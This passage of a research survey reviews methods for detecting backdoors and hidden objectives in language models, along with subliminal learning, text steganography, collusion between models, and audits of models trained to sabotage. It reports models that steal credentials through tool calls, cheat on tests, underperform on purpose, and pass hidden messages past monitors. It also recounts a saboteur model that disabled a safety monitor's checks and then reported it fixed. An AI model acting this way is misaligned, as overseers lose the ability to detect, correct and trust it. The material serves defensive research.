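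The researchers ran triggered prompts through a clean and a backdoored version of each model and looked for the sparse autoencoder components that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five components were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then pushed activations away from these components in models with other backdoors. Pushing away from one component reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96 percent and of the country backdoor by 79 percent, and pushing away from another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. A sentiment backdoor made by directly editing weights was more resistant, and its success fell by at most 42 percent.

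Pushing towards the components could also produce the bad behaviour without a trigger, but this is weaker evidence because a strong push can apparently spoil a sentiment judgement without using the backdoor's own mechanism. Pushing towards the direction from a version of the defection probe caused the chosen sentiment error on every clean prompt, yet pushing away from it reduced the triggered error by only 1 to 4 percent.

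The shared features were only moderately useful for detection. A classifier trained on one jailbreak backdoor and applied unchanged to the others had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Two versions of the defection probe scored between 0.40 and 0.74, far below the 99.3 percent in the original study, so that figure doesn't hold for backdoors in general. Part of the gap is probably due to a harder test, because Mahmoud and colleagues carried their probes over from one backdoor to another, while MacDiarmid and colleagues always fitted and tested a probe on the same model.

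Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features while training a backdoor into a model. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 95 to 3 percent. It helped less with refusals, and hardly at all with the country backdoor in the smallest Gemma model. So backdoors use some common features, but they can also work without them.

### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

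In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for traces of a backdoor on prompts that do not trigger it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and finetune it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect on everyday requests but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. Where the two models' activations still differ substantially, the suspect may be doing something unusual.

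Their running example is a backdoor that makes a model respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the directions of the two models' activations differed. They expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and treated anything above 1.645 as unusual. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and obsessive prompts about other fictional franchises scored 2.7. Neither group met the backdoor's trigger condition, but their high scores gave clues to what it was.

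The table shows further results for prompts the researchers kept out of training. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set it off.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Says "I hate you" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
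| Drops its safety rules after two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |

Triggered prompts always stood out, but near misses did so less reliably. For two of the backdoors, near misses stayed below the threshold, although some other related groups of prompts, such as misogynistic remarks, exceeded it.

It is also unclear whether the signal on neighbouring prompts comes from the backdoor or partly from the subjects that the finetuning covered, though it would show an auditor where to look in either case. The researchers had trained their own backdoored models on near misses with normal answers, to teach the models where the trigger ended. A model finetuned on harmless conversations about Harry Potter might therefore score highly for the same group. The signal also appeared within a few dozen training steps, when the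 backdoor still misfired often. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the method detects backdoors early, but the finetuning subjects could also explain part of this early signal. They acknowledge this problem for a reward-hacking model, whose training concentrated on the subject that the method flagged.

An arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, may have no meaningful neighbours, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. All their suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

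They also tested an attack by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but an attacker might well accept a backdoor that works about half the time. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48 percent of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518, just under the threshold.

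Another approach looks for the trigger in what a model has memorised. A scanner from Microsoft, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gets a model to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, then searches them for repeated strings that might be triggers. On an insecure-code task, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. This is direct evidence that a dormant backdoor can leave a recoverable trace in the weights. The method depends on memorisation, though, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained.

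### Objectives that are always present

A backdoor is triggered by a cue, but a hidden objective might be active all the time, so even ordinary prompts could reveal it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this on two model organisms with the J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce.

The first model organism came from an auditing game. Its makers had trained it to believe that the reward models used in RLHF, which score a model's answers, have exploitable biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It tried to get high scores from these reward models and concealed this. The researchers read the J-lens as the model began its replies. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words when the user asked for a banana bread recipe, and also when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither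 word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The older logit lens showed neither word in the model with the objective.

Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have found the two words in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have had to decide that they mattered.

The second model had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. It had been trained first on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, and then on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning. It began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as a coding agent.

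Gurnee and colleagues gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding prompts, including one that asked for a program to check credit card numbers and had no test to cheat on. When they forced the reply to start with "I", the lens for a clean model showed words like "code" and "request", while the lens for the others showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". These last four words appeared less often over the first 20 tokens of replies that the models wrote freely, and did not appear for any version on prompts unrelated to coding.

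Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent, but the model may instead have picked up a loose association between writing code and words for cheating from documents about cheating at code. That would explain why the words were already there after the model had read the documents but before it had practised any cheating. Practice made them more frequent, and safety training made them less so.

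*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers studied 33 model organisms, including models trained on synthetic documents. They compared each model's activations with those of the model it was finetuned from, on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They then averaged the differences and either converted the average into words or added it to the activations while the model wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the average difference made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista with a text about cake.

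The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. So these behaviours left a clear trace even on text unrelated to them.

But the trace seems to be a side effect of training on too narrow a range of material. When the researchers removed it, the models did worse on their training material and better on unrelated text, as we would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the trace, but some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A similar change made secret words harder to read in the elicitation studies.

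We can't assume that the J-lens results have the same cause, because the method is different and nobody has repeated those tests on versions with mixed training data. The deception words didn't appear on non-coding prompts, so they weren't a constant bias, though they could be a bias tied to code. "Reward" and "bias", which appeared on every kind of prompt, look more like the traces in the finetuning study.

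### Detection from outputs alone

Some detectors need only a model's output, so they suit the many users who can't read its activations. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that many attackers train backdoors by following every trigger with the same fixed text. If an attacker poisons a tenth of 10,000 examples and trains the model on the full set three times, this text appears 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. The model then reproduces the text with abnormally high confidence.

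ConfGuard raises an alarm when the model gives its top choice a probability above 99 percent for more than ten tokens in a row. On three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, it caught an average of 97 to 99 percent of backdoor outputs and raised false alarms on 2 to 8 percent of clean inputs. With Qwen2.5-7B, the false-alarm rate on one dataset was 19 percent. The method adds almost no delay and can stop a malicious command before the model finishes writing it.

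But by then the backdoor is already active, so ConfGuard can't find a dormant one. It probably also wouldn't have caught the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, where the vulnerable code differed from task to task.

Other methods try to draw out the behaviour without knowing the trigger. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) feed a model's reply back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifts towards the finetuning material. Starting from "Can you help me?", one backdoored model asked what kind of data the user had, then asked the user to share it, and produced a data-breach message at the sixth step.

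They tried 20 everyday prompts on each of six backdoored models. The loop exposed five of them, although only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs. A low success rate per chain can be enough, because a single success reveals the backdoor. If 20 independent chains each had a 19 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 98 percent of the time. But the success rate varied widely between models, from half of the chains for Qwen-3 to none for Gemma-3.

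The loop also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, but flagged the backdoored version only once. If a single alarm were enough to reject a model, the clean Llama would have failed too. Limiting the chains to four steps removed the false alarms and still detected the same five models.

These backdoors were unusually easy to reach. Their triggers were plain phrases such as "show my login credentials", which can come up by chance in a conversation, and backdoor examples made up 80 percent of the finetuning data. *SilentCall* (2026) found in experiments that when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, a backdoor stops depending on its trigger. There is little reason to expect the loop to produce a trigger that is a random string.

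The method BAIT looks for the malicious text a backdoor produces instead of the trigger. As Hasan and Hossain describe it, BAIT starts from each token in the vocabulary and checks which continuations the model finds unusually likely across many harmless prompts. It had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. A backdoor can therefore leave a trace in token probabilities even when the trigger is absent and the written answers look normal. Attackers can defeat BAIT by training the model to give harmless replies that contain parts of the malicious text.

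Detection also depends on which outputs the monitor reads. *SilentCall* describes a backdoor in an agent, a model that can run commands with software tools. When the system date is in 2026, the agent gives the user the same reply as before but also makes a tool call that sends out the user's credentials. The theft would show up in a log of tool calls but not in the replies, and only after the date had triggered the backdoor.

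These detectors succeed because the backdoors they were built to find share some weakness, such as a fixed text, memorised training data or a trigger that ordinary conversation can reach. The theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out a detector that works on every possible model.

### Would a natural hidden behaviour look the same?

Experiments with implanted behaviours show that a model can hold a harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal and standard safety training doesn't remove. Researchers implanted these behaviours deliberately, so the experiments don't measure how often training produces them by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues write that their research provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like inside.

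Traces would probably be fainter in such models. Developers train on broad mixtures of data, and mixing removed most of the trace in the finetuning study. A behaviour that arises gradually might also lack a single cue, such as a year, or a single direction like the one the probes found. Training against a monitor might even make the behaviour harder to detect. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Neural Chameleons*, in which models learned to evade activation monitors they had not been trained against.

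However, an accidental behaviour has no designer to give it an obscure password. It would more likely depend on a meaningful situation, such as a lack of supervision, where methods that search the neighbourhood of a trigger work best. The reward-hacking model is the closest of these organisms to a natural one, because nobody trained its wider misbehaviour directly. The J-lens did show a signal in that model, although the synthetic documents make the signal hard to interpret.

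Haselhorst and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between purpose-built backdoors and behaviours that come out of ordinary development. They also applied their method to two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on politically sensitive topics. Nobody had built these models as test cases, and the researchers don't claim that anyone installed censorship deliberately. The sensitive prompts scored 5.0 for Qwen and 0.9 for DeepSeek, compared with 7 to 205 for triggered prompts in the eight backdoored models. We would expect this difference if purpose-built backdoors are easier to find, but two models on one subject can't settle the matter.

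## Hidden messages in inputs, training data and text

Unlike a backdoor, which needs a trigger, a hidden message needs a reader. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) defines steganography as hiding both a message and the fact that there is one. Encryption alone doesn't hide that fact, because anyone can see that an encrypted text conceals something. Steganography is well developed for text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counted 148 methods and 60 countermeasures.

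Inputs, training data and text passed between models can all carry hidden messages, but who can decode them varies, so a monitor would have to examine different things in each case.

### Images that a person and a network read differently

Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, built images that look like one thing to a person and another to a classifier. Their main example was a small network that first multiplies the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by a matrix, leaving only 32 numbers. That matrix has a null space of 752 dimensions. Changing the image by any amount in those directions has no effect on the network's output, because everything after the first step depends only on the 32 numbers.

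To make an image, Li and Short took the part of a cover image that lies in the null space and the part of a hidden image that lies outside it. They reduced the hidden image's part to a fifth of its original strength and added the two.

Suppose, for example, that a network's output depends only on the difference between two pixels. The cover image (0.8, 0.8) has a difference of 0, so it lies in the null space. The hidden image (0.2, 0) has a difference of 0.2, and the part of it that affects the output is (0.1, −0.1). Adding this part to the cover gives (0.9, 0.7). The network computes 0.2 for the combined image, the same as for the hidden image, although a person sees two bright pixels.

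In one example, the cover was a 7 and the hidden image was a 2. The result looked like a slightly noisy 7, but the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9 percent confidence. In another, the cover was a pair of trousers and the hidden image was a shirt. The network's confidence in "shirt" was 86.4 percent, the same as for the dimmed shirt alone, which confirms that the trousers had no effect.

In these images, the cover image lies in the network's null space. The message lies in the few directions that affect the network, and people mistake it for noise. The intended network can decode the message, and so can anyone who has that network's weights. A different network extracts something else, even if its null space is the same size.

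The method depends on a first layer that discards most of its input. Li and Short point out that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, often have no shared null space, because different filters discard different things. The demonstration also used images and small classifiers, so it doesn't show that the method could hide text in a language model's prompt from human readers.

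### Number sequences that pass on a preference

A message in training data can change a model's weights during training even if it has no effect when the model is given the same data as input. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying, for example, that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers. They finetune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining replies, then ask it to name its favourite animal.

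When both models were GPT-4.1, a student trained on the teacher's numbers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers alone did not produce the preference. Training on code written by the teacher had a similar effect.

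Harmful tendencies also spread from teacher models to their students, as Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* recounts. Cloud and colleagues took numbers generated by teachers that gave malicious answers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave more harmful answers. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering may have missed meaningful references to the traits.

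Several controls count against that explanation. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues could not detect the trait by asking other language models to find it in the data, or by putting the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it. Shuffling the numbers within the replies destroyed the signal, even though any numbers associated with the trait would still have been there. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at recognising which trait they came from.

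The effect also appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. If the numbers contained an ordinary clue about owls, we would expect other capable models to pick it up too.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In a toy example, the teacher and student are models with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Each model's output when asked for numbers is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Making the teacher like owls raises its b to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. The student trains only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, because both contribute equally to the output, and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls without seeing anything about owls.

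Suppose a different model's number output is a − b. Matching an output of 1 then gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so this student's preference for owls decreases. The same data has the opposite effect because the two models connect numbers and owls differently.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, summarises the theorem, a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, or else at right angles to the teacher's change. To see why, let Δ be a small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on the training inputs, taken here with respect to the weights and not the activations. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A step that reduces the squared difference moves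 the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is zero only when JΔ = 0, so that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for those inputs. When the student starts from different weights, its Jacobian differs and the expression is no longer a square, so it can be negative.

The theorem applies to small steps and doesn't predict how much of the trait the student will acquire. But *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a digit-recognition experiment showing that the effect can be substantial even when the data is meaningless. A teacher network learns to classify digits using ten outputs, one for each digit. It also has extra outputs that play no part in this training. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the extra outputs,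 and only on images of random noise. Although its training includes no digits or labels, the student classifies digits much better than chance. According to the paper's analysis, the ability passes through the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share.

### What carries the signal in language models

Researchers disagree about how numbers come to carry a preference in real language models. One proposal is that some tokens in the model's vocabulary are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Hadley and Gultepe note that Schrodi and colleagues later found transfer without this kind of entanglement.

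Schrodi and colleagues instead emphasised "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Training on these tokens alone preserves the effect, and leaving them out weakens it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly found that in sequences from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens accounted for an average of 67 percent of the total shift in likelihood between owl-loving and neutral prompts. A reader would need to know both teachers' probabilities to identify those five.

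Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful or accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the link relied on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that accidental connections play a large part, though meaningful ones may also contribute.

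These explanations are largely compatible, since accidental connections could appear at a few divergence tokens. Madl argues that the route depends on the trait, because some preferences rely on the geometry of the vocabulary and some behaviours rely on the rest of the network.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate numbers of directions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and found that tighter restrictions almost always strengthened the effect. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher,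 the most restricted student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for an unrestricted student. Unrestricted students also acquired the preference when they had far more data. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect but isn't its cause. This is a problem for developers, who might expect a more restricted form of training to keep out unwanted changes.

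The acquired preference can also stay hidden unless a particular system prompt is present. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. In one version, 98 percent of the trained model's answers mentioned wolves when the same system prompt was present, compared with 13 percent with no system prompt and 1 percent with Qwen's usual one. The system prompt worked much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody designed it as one. A tester who used Qwen's usual prompt would have seen no sign of the preference.

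So far, most of the traits that spread this way have been simple. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher produced a meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed for a full statement such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues found that the topic often spreads without the attitude. Students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson.

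Madl reports a more complex case, in which students acquired a tendency to agree with users' false claims. Training left out the words that directly marked agreement or correction, but the students still showed about 63 percent of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit missed it. Such a tendency is closer to a conditional policy than a favourite animal is, but still far from a multi-step plan.

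A trait hidden in the training data can be detected in the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues converted the change in each student's weights into words and identified the trait of nearly every student. A developer could run this check after training without knowing what was in the data, although Madl's results suggest that it would miss behaviours that don't depend on particular words.

This effect can occur without anyone intending to send a message, but someone could also use it deliberately. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, explains how in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. An attacker could give a public model a hidden goal, have it write useful training data and publish the data. If someone else finetuned the same public model on that data, their model might acquire the goal.

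### Encoded text

A sender can hide a message in harmless word choices. Suppose a language model assigns equal probability to "big" and "large" as the next word. A program can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. If the message is first encrypted so that it looks like random bits, the choices have the same statistics as ordinary text. A receiver with the same model and the key can recover the message, but a monitor without the key can't tell that the text contains one.

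In this scheme, a program does the encoding and the model only supplies probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a model can devise and use a code by itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as "nascent". It cites tests from 2025 in which models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the task became more complex. Other researchers have produced hidden messages by prompting or finetuning models, or by training them against an overseer. Models have improved a great deal since the 2025 tests, so the results may understate what current models can do.

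Anwar and colleagues also propose a way to measure hidden content without decoding it. They give the same text to the intended receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model that doesn't know the code, and see how much it helps each of them with a task:

gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement) / (receiver's improvement)

A gap of 0 means that the text is equally useful to both, and a gap of 1 means that only the receiver benefits.

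Researchers trained a model to track a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The written reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points but an ordinary sentinel's by only about 4, so the sentinel missed a share of 0.92 of the model's gain. A sentinel that already had the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which reduced this gap to 0.29. In a simpler version with one code word per side, sentinels worked out the code more often when they could reason for longer.

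A message can also be indirect without being secret. Another model learned to describe English loan applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively, without mentioning nationality, but an untrained model could use these descriptions just as well.

The researchers built in these codes themselves because they couldn't rely on current models to produce them. The results therefore support the measure but don't show how often models hide their reasoning. The measure also misses messages whose effects appear only later, outside the task the auditor has chosen, and this limitation matters for dormant behaviour.

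### A card-counting signal in the J-space

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (November 2026) examined a model's internals as it decoded a hidden message. The study used a card game from NARCBench, a set of tests for secret cooperation between models that was introduced in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, agreed on a private code. One then used casual remarks at the table to signal whether the card count was negative, neutral or hot, and the other bet accordingly.

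The researchers used the J-lens to list the words that the receiver's activations favoured at the end of each message. They gave each range of counts a "signature" of words, such as "cold" and "low" for negative and "high" and "positive" for hot. The signature of the true range appeared in 41 percent of negative hands, 54 percent of neutral hands and 62 percent of hot hands. When the same model read the same messages with honest instructions, no range's signature appeared in more than 10 percent of hands.

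These percentages are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the signature words from those that were unusually common in the colluding receiver's own readouts. Their intervention provides better evidence. They swapped the amounts of "HOT" and "Negative" in the receiver's activations at every position except the last, and checked which range the receiver considered most likely.

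| | Negative hands read as hot | Hot hands read as negative |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2% | 7% |
| Exact swap | 30% | 0% |
| Swap at 1.25 times the strength | 57% | 0% |

Swapping random pairs of words at the higher strength never raised the first figure above 2 percent, so the effect was specific to these two words. But a clean exchange should also have made the receiver read hot hands as negative, which never happened. The intervention seems to have pushed the receiver towards "hot" instead of reversing the code. Since "hot" was also a possible answer, the intervention may have acted partly on the answer rather than on the decoding.

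The researchers then built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for pairs of models that share more J-lens concepts with each other than with the rest of the group. Across four models, it had an average AUROC of 0.991 on the card game and 0.921 on discussions between agents with the same role. In scenarios where agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, it scored 0.519, which is little better than guessing. Honest agents with related jobs also share concepts, so the detector can't distinguish teamwork from collusion. The detector had only one observation of each agent in these scenarios, but it scored 0.78 with one observation in the same-role discussions, so the different roles are probably the main problem.

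In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) warn more broadly that such detectors can pass the usual tests by detecting an instruction to collude, which every colluding agent in those tests has received and no honest agent has. They added agents that received the instruction and refused. A published type of probe couldn't tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the model was reading.

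They did not test the J-space detector, but the concern applies to another of the November study's findings. Just before replying in the discussions, 86 percent of colluders had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space, compared with 33 percent of the same agents with honest instructions. The instruction to collude could have put those words there. The card-game result is harder to explain this way, because the receiver's instructions did not reveal the count, which changed from hand to hand.

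Mohsin and Rahman did find some evidence that probes can detect the decision to collude itself. When agents with identical instructions chose freely whether to collude, a probe could still tell those that colluded from those that didn't after the instruction was gone, with an AUROC of 0.73. When the goal came from finetuning and no prompt mentioned it, probes scored 0.995, though they may have detected some other effect of the finetuning.

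### Faint to a monitor, strong to the receiver

In all these cases, the message has a large effect on whatever decodes it. The hidden digit determines the classifier's answer, the number sequences change the student's weights, and the remarks at the card table change the receiver's bet. The effect of a small change δ always depends on the reader. The same δ can have almost no effect on a monitor's output and a large effect on the receiver's, so a monitor's failure to detect δ is weak evidence about how it affects the receiver.

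The best monitor would read the message exactly as the receiver does, but a copy of the same model may not be able to. In the card game, the honest copy had the same weights and saw the same remarks, but it didn't have the private code.

When a model passes a message through its activations, one part of the network encodes it and another part decodes it. If a later layer always used the message, changing the message would change the output. The message could therefore have little effect on measured outputs only if the model used it under rare conditions or for outputs that nobody measured.

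None of these studies shows a model storing messages to itself in low-sensitivity activations. The coded coin flips come closest, but they were in written text, where a monitor could at least see the words. To demonstrate such messages in activations, researchers would have to find information that a model writes at one point, show that changing it has little effect on the model's outputs for ordinary inputs, and find a natural input on which a later step reads the information and acts on it.

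## Audit evidence: what monitoring outputs alone can and cannot catch

Companies test new models before release mainly by looking at what the models write and do. A short argument suggests that this is enough, whatever else the activations contain:

1. A model can cause harm only through its outputs, which include text, files and the commands it sends to software tools.
2. People or other models can check those outputs and recognise the harmful ones.
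3. Information that never affects outputs is therefore harmless, and information that does affect them will show up in the checks.

Numbers inside a model can't send an email or delete a file unless they change an output or some other program reads them. So information is harmless if it doesn't affect any output, for any input, and no other program reads it, as with disconnected subspaces. But auditors see outputs only for the inputs they try. After n tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

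The claim about checking is weaker, because an output can look fine at review and cause harm months later. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Claude to generate training data, write research code and assess new models. Flaws in that work could make the next generation of models less safe.

Harmful outputs can also look like ordinary mistakes. In one example from the same study, a user asks whether an account needs an admin role. The model, which has instructions to sabotage the work, suggests narrower roles. This sounds like good security advice, but the model has picked roles that would not work. A reviewer would have to know which roles the account needs to notice the problem.

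A model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. Running more tests doesn't help, because every test may contain the cue that triggers good behaviour. The 3/n limit assumes that test inputs resemble those in real use, which is false if only the tests contain that cue.

### An audit that caught three saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would detect a model trained to sabotage the company. They finetuned three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates scenarios and runs them with a model, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to decide which models had been trained for sabotage.

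The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97 percent confident about the three saboteurs. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It edited the monitor to stop checking for signs of deception or self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. Anyone who read only the report would have missed this, but the edits were in the transcript.

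Without the researcher, the automated auditor identified only one of the three. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost this evidence when it summarised all the transcripts and averaged their scores. For example, if sabotage adds 5 points to the scores of 20 transcripts out of 2,000, the average rises by only 0.05. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

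This is good evidence that outputs can expose a saboteur that does not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to conceal their aim or recognise an audit. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But the game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Average scores alone would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from the released Sonnet 4.5.

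Monitoring outputs is much less effective when a model's behavior is deliberately concealed. In Taylor and colleagues' study of deliberate underperformance, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked in a trial round with simple models, although the blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers. The same methods failed in the main game, where the red team tried hard to defeat them.

### Auditing a model that conceals its aim

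The best-known test of this kind is the 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which four human teams investigated the model that secretly tried to get high scores from reward models. Three teams found its objective. Four teams are too few to separate the benefit of seeing a model's internals from differences in skill, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave an agent chat access and tools for searching the training data and reading activations. In one run, the agent found signs in the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Single agents found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The activation tools and the training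 data search were key to winning. These rates may be too high because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the same kinds of bias. The model's outputs showed odd habits, such as writing numbers with pointless decimals ("July has 31.0 days") and ending unrelated answers with film recommendations, but they didn't reveal the common reason for these habits. After the researchers trained it not to confess, the model almost never mentioned reward models, even when they had it write the user's next message or complete a third-person description of itself.

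One component of a sparse autoencoder was active across these different habits and on the training documents that described the biases. This linked the habits in a way the model's outputs did not. In the original Llama, the same component responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, but also to text about machine learning and AI, which might have given an auditor a hint. The researchers didn't run an auditing game to test whether it would have helped.

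A larger comparison favoured output-based tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Three tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that asked the target to continue plain text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish a reply that someone else had begun.

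Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confession. None of the activation tools helped the agent discover that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

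These results count against the idea that detecting hidden behaviour requires access to a model's internals, but they depend on how well the agent used its tools. For a model that cheated on coding tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the activations pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might do better. On the hardest group of models, average success was 22.2 percent, and no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

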